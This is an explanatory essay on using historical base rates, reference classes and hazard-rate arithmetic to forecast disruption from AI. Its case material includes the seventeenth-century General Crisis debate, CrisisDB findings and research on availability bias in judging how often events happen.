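# Historical base rates for catastrophe and upheaval, and how to use them in forecasting disruption from AI

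## Base rates, reference classes and the question about AI

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened, per year or per case, without regard to the particulars of the case being forecast. Insurers use base rates to price policies, and forecasters of wars, elections and building projects often start from them. Applying base rates to artificial intelligence (AI) means asking how often large numbers of people have died, governments have fallen or economies have changed structure, and then how far AI justifies departing from those figures. One difficulty is that people who expect very different things from AI all appeal to the past.

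Some arguments about AI start from how rarely predicted upheavals happen. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, set out this reasoning before disagreeing with it. When someone announces that college will be obsolete in ten years, the obvious reply is that colleges have survived for centuries. Applied to AI, the reasoning is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two hundred years, while an AI able to automate scientific research might imply growth of 100% a year, which has never happened. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes a similar recent view, from the essay "AI as Normal Technology" by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet, and on this view AI will probably change life gradually.

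Others look at the past and see how often calm has ended. The economist Tyler Cowen made that case in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen argued that nearly all living Americans have lived in a bubble "outside of history", having known only physical safety, American dominance and an absence of truly radical technological change. The printing press brought science and industry, but the Wars of Religion also followed it. Cowen predicts that the present calm will end, but he does not predict disaster. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad and treats every specific scenario as unlikely. However, the calm he describes is American, and Cambodians and Congolese of the same age have lived through major upheaval.

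An experiment in spring 2023 shows how wide the gap can be. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and eleven people concerned about AI. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse without recovery, by 2100. Over eight weeks of reading and argument, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed, among other things, about how long AI would take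 to go far beyond humans in every relevant field and how commonly AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction. The sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

### Reference classes and the two views

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The sceptics had chosen something like ordinary stretches of human history, while the concerned group had chosen encounters between a more intelligent species and a less intelligent one. Both classes consist of real cases, but they give very different base rates. A forecaster who relies on the record of similar cases is taking the outside view, and one who reasons from the causes at work in the present case is taking the inside view.

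The distinction goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. The term "inside view" was in print by 1993, in Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a publisher guessing how many copies a new novel will sell. A publisher taking the inside view considers the author, the style and the plot, while one taking the outside view ignores these at first and looks at how novels of this type usually sell. People rely on information about the particular case even when it is thin, which Kahneman and Tversky thought was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

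They also gave a method for combining a hunch with the category average. Suppose an editor's hunch is that a book will sell 12,000 copies, books in its category average 4,000, and the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell more 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the editor's skill, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfection, is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The estimate should then move 0.6 of the way from the average to the hunch: 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An editor with no skill should forecast 4,000 for every book. For AI, the skill figure is hard to estimate, because nobody has a record of ranking civilisations by their prospects and then checking the rankings against what happened.

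They considered the objection that a forecaster who always pulls estimates toward the average will almost never predict an exceptional case, which is close to what a worried reader of the AI debate would say. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch the exceptions only by also predicting exceptions in many cases that turn out ordinary. That reply is good enough for novels. It is less satisfactory where one missed exception does more harm than a great many false alarms. In those cases, it is better to give the exceptional outcome a probability, even a small one, and decide on precautions separately.

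Choosing the reference class takes the most judgement. The publisher could use the same author's earlier books, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. Narrowing the class excludes cases that may have little in common with the one being forecast, but it leaves hardly any data. This problem is acute for AI. The 2026 essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* asks whether the right class is technological revolutions or the emergence of a smarter species. It concedes that even technological revolutions are so few and so varied that a forecaster's opinion about what is new could overwhelm the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky had already warned that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data, because the outcomes that matter lie in the future. They advised estimating the distribution from present cases and adjusting it for trend.

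The best evidence that the outside view helps comes from forecasting tournaments, in which thousands of people assign probabilities to the possible answers to questions that later events settle. US intelligence agencies sponsored a series of these tournaments between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some entrants to a training module of less than an hour that taught, among other things, the use of base rates. The trained group's Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between forecast and outcome, were 6 to 11% better than the control group's. The module also covered averaging, updating and common biases, so the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone.

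In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) examined the reasons forecasters wrote for their predictions. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between June and September 2019. One entrant reasoned about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Across several tournaments, the most accurate forecasters referred to past cases more often than the rest. The researchers added that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude reference class of dissimilar cases.

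Those questions ran for weeks or months, but the ones about AI run for decades, and there is little evidence on forecasting that far ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Knowledge of causes seems to improve long-range forecasts on only some subjects, and there is no obvious way to tell beforehand whether it would help with AI.

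### Mass death, political breakdown and economic reorganisation

Disruption is large, rapid change that breaks existing arrangements. It can mean that very many people die, that a political order collapses, or that people come to earn their living in different ways. People arguing about AI easily slip from one meaning to another. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* mentions unemployment, riots, national collapse and nuclear war within two sentences of one another. Yet each has its own historical record, and an era that was terrible by one measure can be quiet by another.

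Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* defines a strict catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which today would mean about 80 million people. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 killed tens of millions, but the Communist Party stayed in power throughout. In Czechoslovakia, by contrast, the communist government fell in November 1989 and the country ceased to exist at the end of 1992, but almost nobody died as a result of either event. England's economy was reorganised between about 1780 and 1850, as work moved from fields and cottages into mills and towns, while Parliament and the Crown survived intact. Death rates in the crowded industrial towns were very high, but no English event of those decades killed anywhere near 1% of the world's population.

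So the fact that no recent war has matched the Second World War doesn't show that jobs are safe, and 80 million deaths are no more likely because England's mill towns are a precedent for AI. One kind of disruption can cause another, though. Steinhardt notes that political unrest caused by famine started the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, and that drought, hunger and disease then caused many of the deaths. But the chance that lost jobs will bring down governments, or that fallen governments will lead to mass death, needs its own estimate, even when the word "disruption" covers all three.

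Changing the definition of the event and the deadline can shrink a disagreement that looked impossible to resolve. The two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study were more than a hundredfold apart on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. They were also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being. On that question, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

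### From a yearly rate to a probability

A deadline matters because risk accumulates. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. To turn it into the probability of at least one event over a longer period, a forecaster needs one formula:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

Here exp is the exponential function. If the hazard were 1% a year, for example, the chance of getting through one year without the event would be 0.99. The chance of getting through fifty years would be 0.99^50, or about 0.61, which leaves a 39% chance that the event happens at least once. The formula gives about the same answer in one step, since 1 − exp(−0.01 × 50) = 1 − exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.39.

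Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts that people take instead of doing this calculation. One is to add the yearly figures, which gives 50% for the example above and 100% after a century, when the right answer is about 63%. The other is to average them, so that a risk of 1% a year stays at 1% however long the period. Over short periods, adding is nearly right but averaging is already far too low. At 1% a year, the risk over five years is 4.9%, while adding gives 5% and averaging gives 1%.

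The formula also explains some of the opening dispute. At a constant hazard of 1% a year, a person who predicts every January that nothing terrible will happen that year is right 99 times in 100, yet the chance of at least one such event over an eighty-year life is 55%. People who think upheaval is rare and people who think few lifetimes escape it may therefore have the same rate in mind but be looking at different spans of time. If the hazard is constant, a long calm doesn't make an event overdue. After fifty quiet years, the chance of one in the next fifty is still 39%.

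Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether the hazard is constant. If the rate changes, the forecaster replaces rate × years with the sum of the yearly rates. Suppose the invented hazard stays at 1% a year for 25 years and then rises to 3% a year for the next 25. The sum is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which gives a probability of 63% over the 50 years, compared with 39% if the hazard had stayed at 1%.

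### The order of work

The formula's accuracy depends on the rate that goes into it, and finding a defensible rate takes several steps, best done in a fixed order. The forecaster first defines the event with a threshold, a place and a deadline, because "upheaval" is too vague to count or check. The next step is to correct the record, since both school history and surviving documents greatly overrepresent disasters from some periods. The forecaster then counts the remaining events, divides by the number of years covered, and tests whether the rate has changed, since a count going back centuries includes years before antibiotics or nuclear weapons existed. The last steps are to choose which technologies to compare AI with, adjust for what is particular to AI, and make the forecast.

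Adjusting for AI comes late because a forecaster who begins with a view about AI will find cases to suit it. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* is unusually candid about this. It discusses agriculture and industry first because they had prompted its thesis. The author then asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history, and whether each was plausibly net negative at first for most of the people affected. The author admits in a footnote that the second question was leading. The thesis may still be right, but answers obtained this way cannot supply a base rate for it.

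## Deciding whether a past era was stable

Defining the event is the first step, and it is hard because historians can know a period well and still disagree about whether it was stable. In 1938 the American historian Roger Merriman compared six revolts of the mid-seventeenth century to judge whether the "world revolution" his contemporaries talked about was likely, and he thought it was not. Some later historians have described the same decades as a worldwide breakdown of governments, others as a fairly ordinary run of local revolts. They agree on most of the facts but differ over what to measure, whose experience to count, how much of the world to include and how long a period to judge at once.

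### What to measure, for whom, where and over how long

Whether an era counts as stable depends on the measure, as France in the 1650s shows. The Fronde, a series of revolts against the crown, ran from 1648 to 1653. Geoffrey Parker's 2008 article *Crisis and Catastrophe* cites burial registers from the countryside around Paris. In most of the parishes with a total for 1652, almost a quarter of the population vanished that year. In 1655 the king's uncle declared the monarchy finished, but Louis XIV went on to become the most powerful king France had ever had. Those years were a disaster if the measure is deaths, but only a difficult period if it is whether the regime survived.

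Whether an era counts as stable also depends on whose lives the historian considers. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes England after the Black Death, which killed 30% to 50% of the population. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 tried to freeze wages and threatened to imprison people who changed jobs, but it failed and wages rose. For landowners, the social order was breaking down, while labourers who survived the plague could bargain for the first time. Wage records leave out the people who died, so a historian who looks only at wages could conclude that the epidemic made life better.

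Whether an era counts as stable can also depend on the region chosen. The United Kingdom of the 1840s looks stable only if Ireland is left out. England had no famine in that decade and no revolution in 1848, but Ireland, under the same Parliament, lost about a million people to hunger and disease between 1845 and 1852.

Whether a region looks calm, moderately restless or in uproar can depend on the dates chosen. Parker reports 459 popular revolts in Aquitaine, in south-west France, between 1590 and 1715, or about 3.6 a year. But 282 of them fell between 1635 and 1660, at nearly eleven a year, and in the 45 years before that there was only about one a year. The dates 1635 and 1660 enclose the peak. A historian who chooses the dates after seeing where the revolts fall can find a crisis in almost any long record, because random events also cluster.

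### The General Crisis of the seventeenth century

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the General Crisis, the idea that the troubles of the seventeenth century were parts of a single event. The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm gave the economic version in *The General Crisis of the European Economy in the 17th Century* (1954). Baltic trade, measured by the tolls ships paid to pass through the Sound, peaked between 1590 and 1620, collapsed in the 1620s and stayed low until about 1680. French trade with the eastern Mediterranean halved between 1620 and 1635 and had almost vanished by the 1650s. The Dutch East India Company paid no dividend in sixteen of the years from 1602 to 1782, all of them between 1627 and 1687.

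Hobsbawm argued that sixteenth-century growth had run into a limit. Most Europeans were peasants who made what they needed and bought little, so merchants did best by selling luxuries to the few who could afford them. Mass production needed many wage workers who were also customers, and it could not spread until rural society had changed. He admitted that England, Sweden and the Dutch Republic had advanced while the Mediterranean declined, and that "we simply do not know" what had happened to Europe's total production.

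A boom in England is compatible with Hobsbawm's general crisis because he used "crisis" to mean a turning point. Dewald points out in *Chronology and Meaning*, a history of the debate, that the word can also mean hard times. Hobsbawm later said that the revolution he really wanted to explain was the Industrial Revolution. Defining a crisis by what it led to is a legitimate way to write history, but it makes his crisis almost useless for a base rate. Nobody living in 1650 could have known which troubles of the time would lead to factories, and forecasters today can't know which current troubles will prove to be turning points.

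Hobsbawm also thought that only government improved, as most of Europe settled into stable absolute monarchies. Hugh Trevor-Roper, a conservative, located the crisis in government. In a 1959 essay, republished as *Trevor-Roper on the General Crisis of the 17thC* (2001), he noted that the revolutions of the 1640s and 1650s seem to have local causes when studied separately, but look almost like one general revolution when put side by side. In his view, royal courts and their salaried officials had grown too expensive for the societies that paid for them, and the "country" turned on the "court". An early critic found this paradoxical because, on Trevor-Roper's own account, the Netherlands had wholly cured these abuses half a century earlier and France had partly done so, while Spain had not even tried.

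J. H. Elliott, a historian of Spain, made a more damaging objection in his 1968 lecture "Revolution and Continuity in Early Modern Europe". If the 1640s were a general crisis, he asked, what about the 1560s? The French Wars of Religion began in 1562, the Dutch revolt in 1566, the rising of the Moriscos of Granada in 1568 and the Northern Rebellion in England in 1569. Clusters of revolt may have been common in early modern Europe. Elliott also thought that historians had imported the ideas of "revolution" and "class conflict" from later centuries. He described the rebels themselves as "obsessed by renovation", meaning the return of old customs and privileges. Holt, who quotes the phrase in *Burgundian Netherlands to Dutch Republic*, replies that rebels sometimes used such talk deliberately to disguise something new. A forecaster who counts only revolts that aimed to change the system will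 therefore have trouble deciding which revolts to count.

Elliott's point counts strongly against treating the 1640s as unique, but the period could still have been unusual. In Aquitaine, revolts were about ten times as frequent between 1635 and 1660 as in the previous 45 years. In Provence they rose only from 2.4 to about 6 a year, so the size of the change varied even within France.

The Danish historian Niels Steensgaard pointed out in 1978 that the Dutch economy was expanding during the supposed crisis. By 1990 he thought other questions had superseded the debate, which he dated from 1954 to 1978. Yet Dewald mentions a bibliography of 99 works on the subject, 24 of them published after 1990. The Dutch example is also less clear than it looks, because the economy grew amid war and political instability. Parker's figures put the Dutch Republic at peace for only fourteen of the sixty years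 between 1618 and 1678, and it radically changed its form of government in 1650.

Parker revived the idea of a General Crisis by extending it to the whole world. He lists 49 major revolts and revolutions between 1635 and 1666, from Mexico to Japan, and says more states broke down at the same time in the mid-seventeenth century than in any other age. In China, major armed uprisings rose from fewer than ten in the 1610s to more than eighty in the 1630s, and the Ming dynasty fell in 1644. According to government records, China's cultivated land fell from 191 million acres in 1602 to 67 million in 1645. Parker also checked contemporary laments against later research, and some that sound exaggerated hold up. A minister in Württemberg wrote in 1638 that barely a third of his parishioners were still alive, and a government survey that year found only a quarter of the duchy's prewar population still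 in their homes.

Since Ming China and Stuart Scotland had little in common politically, Parker looked for a cause that could have affected both and settled on climate. Temperatures fell by perhaps 1 to 2 °C during the coldest part of the Little Ice Age, and harvests failed on marginal land. Hungry people moved to crowded towns or rebelled, while governments kept demanding taxes for their wars. Parker treats the cooling as a necessary condition of the crisis, a weaker claim than that it caused every revolt.

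The climate argument explains why distant places might have suffered together, but not why their fates differed so much. Victor Lieberman has argued that Siam, Burma and Vietnam grew stronger over the seventeenth century. The timing isn't a perfect fit either, since the long lull in sunspots that climatologists associate with the cold lasted from about 1645 to 1715, but revolts in Aquitaine had dropped to about two a year after 1660. In the same journal issue as Parker's article, Michael Marmé, a historian of China, asked in his title whether this sort of history paints "bull's-eyes around bullet holes". Cold probably raised the risk of upheaval in many countries at once, but it is hard to say by how much without looking just as closely at the cold decades in which little happened.

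Forecasters can't simply count the entries on Parker's list either. It includes the fall of the Ming, but also riots in Istanbul, a failed conspiracy in Tokyo and the proclamation of a Messiah at Izmir. Five entries belong to the collapse of the Ming and the Manchu conquest that followed. His claim that no other age compares also depends on the length of the window. He accepts that many states broke down at the end of the Bronze Age and in late antiquity, but excludes those cases because they took centuries rather than two decades. The claim is open to challenge even over a short window, since the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman monarchies all fell between 1917 and 1922. The mid-seventeenth century could therefore count as 49 events, one event or none, depending on the historian.

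### The Mid-Tudor Crisis

England under Edward VI and Mary I, from 1547 to 1558, is a smaller case that is easier to analyze. Whitney Jones gave the period its label in 1973 with *The Mid-Tudor Crisis*. Jones argued that weak rulers, two large rebellions in 1549, religious reversals, factional fighting and a steep fall in real wages together threatened the Tudor state.

Revisionists, most prominently David Loades, replied that the term "crisis of the state" should be used only when the institutions of government are close to collapse. But the Privy Council, the local magistrates, the revenue courts and Parliament all kept working. The revisionists also compared the period with the years before and after it. The Pilgrimage of Grace in 1536 was more dangerous than any rising in 1549, and the food shortages of 1596–1598 were far worse than the cloth trade slump of 1551–1552.

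In 2005 John Matusiak accepted that there had been no crisis of the state, but thought the revisionists had made the period sound too comfortable. Epidemics in 1556 and 1558 cut the population by about 200,000, or 6%. Real wages in 1559 were 60% lower than fifty years earlier, when people spent about 80% of their earnings on food. The government was stable while its subjects suffered, so much of the disagreement disappears once political breakdown and mass death are scored separately. The deaths came to less than 0.1% of the world's population, far below the 1% threshold for a catastrophe.

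### From verdicts to a database

Another approach is to record the same facts about many cases instead of seeking a single verdict. Researchers do this in CrisisDB, part of the Seshat databank, which turns what historians know about past societies into comparable data. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) used CrisisDB to study 168 cases from prehistory to the industrial age. They criticize earlier theories of crisis for relying on a few famous examples, such as the fall of Rome.

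A 2024 preprint of the study defines a crisis as a period of high stress in which unrest, failing institutions or political instability seem to be increasing compared with roughly the previous fifty years. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn 2024) gives the details. The definition deliberately includes the run-up and aftermath as well as the violence, so both the French Revolution and Japan's Meiji Restoration qualify. The team collected about 250 cases by asking specialists and searching the literature, then dropped about a third because they had too little reliable information.

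That procedure makes cases comparable once they are in the database, but historians still decide which ones enter. The preprint's abstract refers to "crises suggested by historians" (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2024). Mid-Tudor England would be a hard case under the definition, because the fifty years before 1547 included the Pilgrimage of Grace.

For each case, researchers recorded consequences such as civil war, revolution, epidemic, loss of population, the assassination of a ruler, conquest by a rival and the break-up of the state. The severity score is the number of these that occurred, out of fifteen. Reforms, such as a wider right to vote, have a separate score. Because the severity score counts kinds of trouble rather than deaths, the Great Chinese Famine, which toppled no government, would probably rank below a civil war that had more of these consequences but killed far fewer people.

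The main finding is that there was no typical crisis. According to FJehn, the median crisis lasted 22 years, but some were over within a year and others lasted more than two hundred. About half involved some kind of civil war, and only about 5% ended in some form of collapse. The outcomes were uncorrelated with one another. In the preprint, Hoyer and colleagues add that a society's territory, religion, administrative size and place in time did little to predict the outcomes. Worse crises were no more likely to lead to reform. Reforms followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution and 23% of the others. Knowing that a society is in crisis therefore does little to help a forecaster predict which outcome will follow, and the overall percentages may be the best available starting point.

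FJehn also reports that crises did not become less severe over time. Major crises were as likely among the cases from 1850 as among those from 1000 BC, and those of the last thousand years were, if anything, slightly worse. Two opposing biases affect this result. Mild crises in the distant past probably left no record, so the ancient cases that survive are likely to be the bad ones. But severity is measured by counting how many of fifteen outcomes occurred, and an epidemic or a murdered king in 900 BC may have left no trace, which would make an old crisis look milder than it was. The flat trend is therefore weak evidence in either direction. It also covers only how bad crises were once they happened, so it would look the same if crises had become ten times rarer.

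### Why a list of crises has no frequency

A list of 168 crises is not enough to calculate how often crises happen. A forecaster also has to know how many years of history the researchers searched and how many of those years were quiet.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the 168 crises came from societies with a combined 20,000 years of recorded history. The rate would be 168 ÷ 20,000, or 0.84% a year for each society. The chance that a society enters at least one crisis within fifty years would then be 1 − exp(−50 × 0.0084), or 34%. If the same crises came from 100,000 years of history, the rate would be 0.17% a year and the fifty-year chance only 8%. The list of crises alone cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth.

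The list can still be used to estimate how crises turn out once they have begun, such as the 5% that ended in collapse. But that figure also depends on which cases are missing. Five per cent of 168 is about eight collapses. If historians have overlooked one mild crisis for every crisis they recorded, the true share is eight in 336, or about 2.4%. FJehn suspects that very minor crises are missing because people write less down when almost nothing happens.

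Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues examine some of these milder cases in *Crises Averted* (*Cliodynamics*, 2025). They start from structural-demographic theory, which attributes unrest to falling living standards for most people, too many people competing for elite positions, and a state short of money. They argue that these pressures build up in similar ways in many societies but lead to very different outcomes. Late sixteenth-century France is at the severe end, with repeated civil wars, massacres, an assassinated king and over three million dead. The Medang kingdom in eighth-century Indonesia is at the mild end, because its ruling families, who were of different religions, fought over power with so little violence that many historians see no crisis.

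The paper focuses on four societies that got through crises with reforms: early republican Rome, England in the early nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era around 1900. In Rome, the plebeians withdrew from the city in 494 BCE to protest against debt, rents and military service. Over the next two centuries the ruling class gave them tribunes, abolished debt bondage, handed out some land and, in 287 BCE, accepted that plebeian assemblies could make law. No major popular disruption followed for more than a century. Then the same grievances returned, senators murdered the reformer Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BCE, and intermittent civil war followed for about a hundred years. An observer in 150 BCE would have called the reforms a success, but by 50 BCE they might have seemed only to have postponed the trouble.

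The English case runs from the Peterloo massacre of 1819 to the People's Charter of 1838, a petition for political reform. That end date is a problem because the Charter started the Chartist movement, and the Newport Rising of 1839 and the mass strikes of 1842 came later. Ending the case before the worst of the unrest makes the crisis look milder, though England would probably still count as mild compared with sixteenth-century France if the later events were included.

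These cases show that serious pressure does not always end in disaster, but they don't provide the denominator needed to calculate how often it does. Hoyer and colleagues call such escapes rare, but they also observe that scholars prefer to write about dramatic crises, so nobody knows how rare the escapes are. The four cases also include only societies that were already under strain. To estimate a frequency, researchers would have to divide each society's history into equal periods, say 25 years each, and score every one, including those in which little happened. This would be tedious, and historians have had little reason to write about many of those periods.

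### Comparing eras by a single lifetime

Counts of revolts and deaths don't measure how much ordinary life changed, which matters a great deal in arguments about AI. To capture this, the R Street essay compares two invented Americans. Thomas Avery is born in 1865 to a poor farming family in Georgia that ploughs with mules and cooks over an open fire. He moves to Chicago, works in meatpacking and steel, ends up supervising clerks at an insurance company, and dies in 1945 in a world of cars, electric light and atomic bombs. Mary Gonzalez is born in Newark in 1945, rises from legal secretary to head of human resources at a law firm, and dies in 2025. She has seen the civil rights movement and the internet, but she has always lived with cars, high schools, wage labour and much the same political institutions.

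The paper concludes that the deep structure of life changed in the earlier period but not in the later one. It adds that even famous revolutions often changed people's lives very little. An English labourer who lived from 1760 to 1820 might have heard of steam engines and still spent his whole life digging ditches. On AI, the paper finds signs of strain in work and institutions but no transformation yet, based on evidence mostly from 2024 and 2025.

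The comparison captures changes in daily routine that death tolls don't measure, but its result depends heavily on the two people chosen. Thomas starts on a farm and moves to a city, while Mary starts in a city, so part of the apparent difference between their eras is a difference between city and country life. If Thomas had been born in Manhattan, he would have grown up with gaslight, newspapers and wage work. The choice of dates also matters. Only about one American farm in ten had electricity in the early 1930s, so a farm child born in 1925 could have gone from kerosene lamps to email by 2005.

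The verdict, like the calm Cowen described, holds only for Americans. A Chinese villager born in 1945 could have lived through revolution, famine and the Cultural Revolution, and then seen hundreds of millions leave farms for cities. Both of the essay's characters live to be eighty, so the method can't account for mass death.

A fairer version of this comparison would sample people at random from each era's census and parish records and collect the same facts about each person, such as whether they left farming, whether their government fell, and how many of their children died. Economists do a small part of this when they measure occupational churn, the total change in occupations' shares of employment. Until someone does the rest, the current comparison is more useful for choosing what to measure than for deciding which era was more stable.

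### A definition that two strangers would score alike

A good test of a definition is whether two people who have never met, and who expect different things from AI, would give the same period the same score. To pass it, the forecaster has to settle several points before looking at the period:

1. Name one kind of disruption: mass death, political breakdown or economic reorganisation.
2. Choose a measure and a numerical threshold, or an event that plainly either happened or did not.
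3. Say whose experience counts, and whether the dead and the displaced are included.
4. Draw the borders and keep them the same for every period.
5. Fix the length of the window and its starting date.
6. Name the sources, and say what to do when they disagree or are silent.
7. Score every window, including the quiet ones.

The German lands from 1600 to 1650, a period that includes the Thirty Years' War, are a good test case for the rules below. Parker reproduces seven historians' estimates of the population, some for Germany within its 1871 frontiers and some for the Holy Roman Empire. Each estimate uses the same borders throughout. The rules count all inhabitants and use half-century windows starting in 1600. They count an event only if every estimate agrees, and score it "unknown" if evidence is missing.

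| Kind of disruption | Rule | Score for 1600–1650 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Population at the end of the window is at least 20% lower than at the start | Yes | All seven estimates in Parker show a fall of 20% or more |
| Political breakdown | The Empire ceases to exist, or its ruling dynasty loses the throne by force | No | The Habsburgs were still emperors in 1650, and the Empire lasted until 1806 |
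| Economic reorganisation | Farming's share of the workforce changes by at least ten percentage points | Unknown | No census of occupations exists for either date |

The first rule measures population loss, which includes people who fled and children never born as well as deaths. Two strangers could still apply it and get the same answer, which they could not do with "an age of crisis". They might well object to the rules. Someone who cared about individual principalities, for example, could point out that Bohemia's throne changed hands by force in 1620 and write a different rule that counts it. Arguing about the rules is more useful than arguing about whether the age was stable, because both sides can see what they disagree about.

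The table also shows how much the result depends on the threshold and the length of the window. If the first rule required a fall of 25%, two of the seven estimates would not meet it and the answer would change to no. Under the 20% rule, the half-centuries beginning in 1650 and 1700 have no event because the population was growing again, so the count is one event in three windows. With a single window from 1600 to 1750, the same estimates give no event, because by 1750 the population was at or above its old level.

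## Correcting for the prominence of upheaval in taught history

A forecaster with a clear definition still has to find the cases. Recalling them is the easiest method, but it is unreliable because teachers and textbook writers build history lessons around events such as wars, revolutions and the fall of dynasties. Anyone who later wonders how often wars broke out will try to think of some and, if several come to mind quickly, will conclude that wars were common. Quiet decades had no lessons of their own, so people recall nothing from them that might lower the estimate.

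If this account is right, people judge dramatic events to be more frequent than they are because those events come to mind easily, which is called salience bias. Psychologists have good evidence for parts of the account. It is less certain that history lessons lead people to overestimate how often upheaval happens, and some people probably underestimate it.

### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

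In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people estimate how common something is from how easily they can think of examples. In one study, 152 people said whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is much easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place, such as "ask". About 2,900 people made the same mistake in a 2016 study by Ebersole and colleagues, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

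Another of their experiments more closely resembles a history lesson. People listened to a recording of 39 names, of which 19 belonged to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Some listeners then wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the others. The very famous names made up 49% of the recording but 59% of what people remembered. Other listeners judged whether the recording had more men or more women, and 80 out of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the very famous names. These listeners had at least heard every name, whereas most history students never hear about most quiet decades.

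People don't have to list the wars they were taught about for those wars to affect their estimates. Tversky and Kahneman gave people seven seconds to guess how many flowers, Russian novelists or other examples of a category they could name in two minutes. Across the categories, the guesses had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers people actually named. A quick feeling that there were "lots of wars" could come from the same ability to judge how many examples one could recall.

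People also forget the cases in which nothing happened. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who recalls past patients who attempted suicide and notices that nearly all were severely depressed. Depression then looks like a strong warning sign, but most depressed patients never attempt suicide, and they are harder to remember. It is easy to make the same mistake with technology. People who know some European history can connect the printing press with the Wars of Religion, but the connection means little unless they also look at inventions that were not followed by war.

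Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters pairs drawn from 41 causes of death and asked which one killed more Americans, and by how many times. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but 80% of the students chose accidents, and on average the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many. They also judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, which killed about twenty times as many people.

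In a further experiment, people estimated yearly deaths directly, and their figures were too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. Nobody in the United States had died of smallpox since 1949, but the average estimates in two groups were 88 and 37 deaths a year. Disease of all kinds killed about 1.7 million Americans a year, and both groups put the figure below 100,000. If the pattern holds for history, people will tend to overestimate very rare catastrophes, even ones that aren't vivid, and underestimate steady losses that don't occur as distinct events.

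Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that press coverage distorted people's estimates of how common different causes of death are. They read 184 daily issues of a local Oregon newspaper and found reports of 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. Nineteen of the 41 causes they studied never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. This became a standard account of how people misjudge risk, in which newspapers over-report dramatic deaths and readers then overestimate how common they are.

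The second half of that story has not held up well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 data along with two later studies, one of 45 people in Germany and one of 85 in Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three, but only the American participants in the 1970s overestimated dramatic causes relative to quiet ones. The combined data were about seven times more likely if there was no such effect than if there was one. The best predictor of people's estimates was the number of cases they knew of among their family, friends and acquaintances. People seem able to discount the news when they have better information.

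It's uncertain whether people discount history lessons in the same way. They can check newspaper stories about tornadoes against how people they knew died, but they don't know anyone who lived through the 1640s. Lessons, films and novels may be most people's only sample of that period, so the bias could be stronger for distant history than for causes of death. That is a guess, and Pachur's results are a good reason not to treat the bias as established.

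### What students name as important

The best-known evidence on how people remember world history comes from surveys led by the psychologist James Liu. In *Social representations of events and people in world history across 12 cultures*, Liu, Goldstein-Hawes and colleagues (2005) asked six Asian and six Western samples open-ended questions about the most important events in world history and the most influential people of the last thousand years. The answers centred on politics, war and the recent past, with the World Wars and Hitler at the top. Few answers concerned economics or science.

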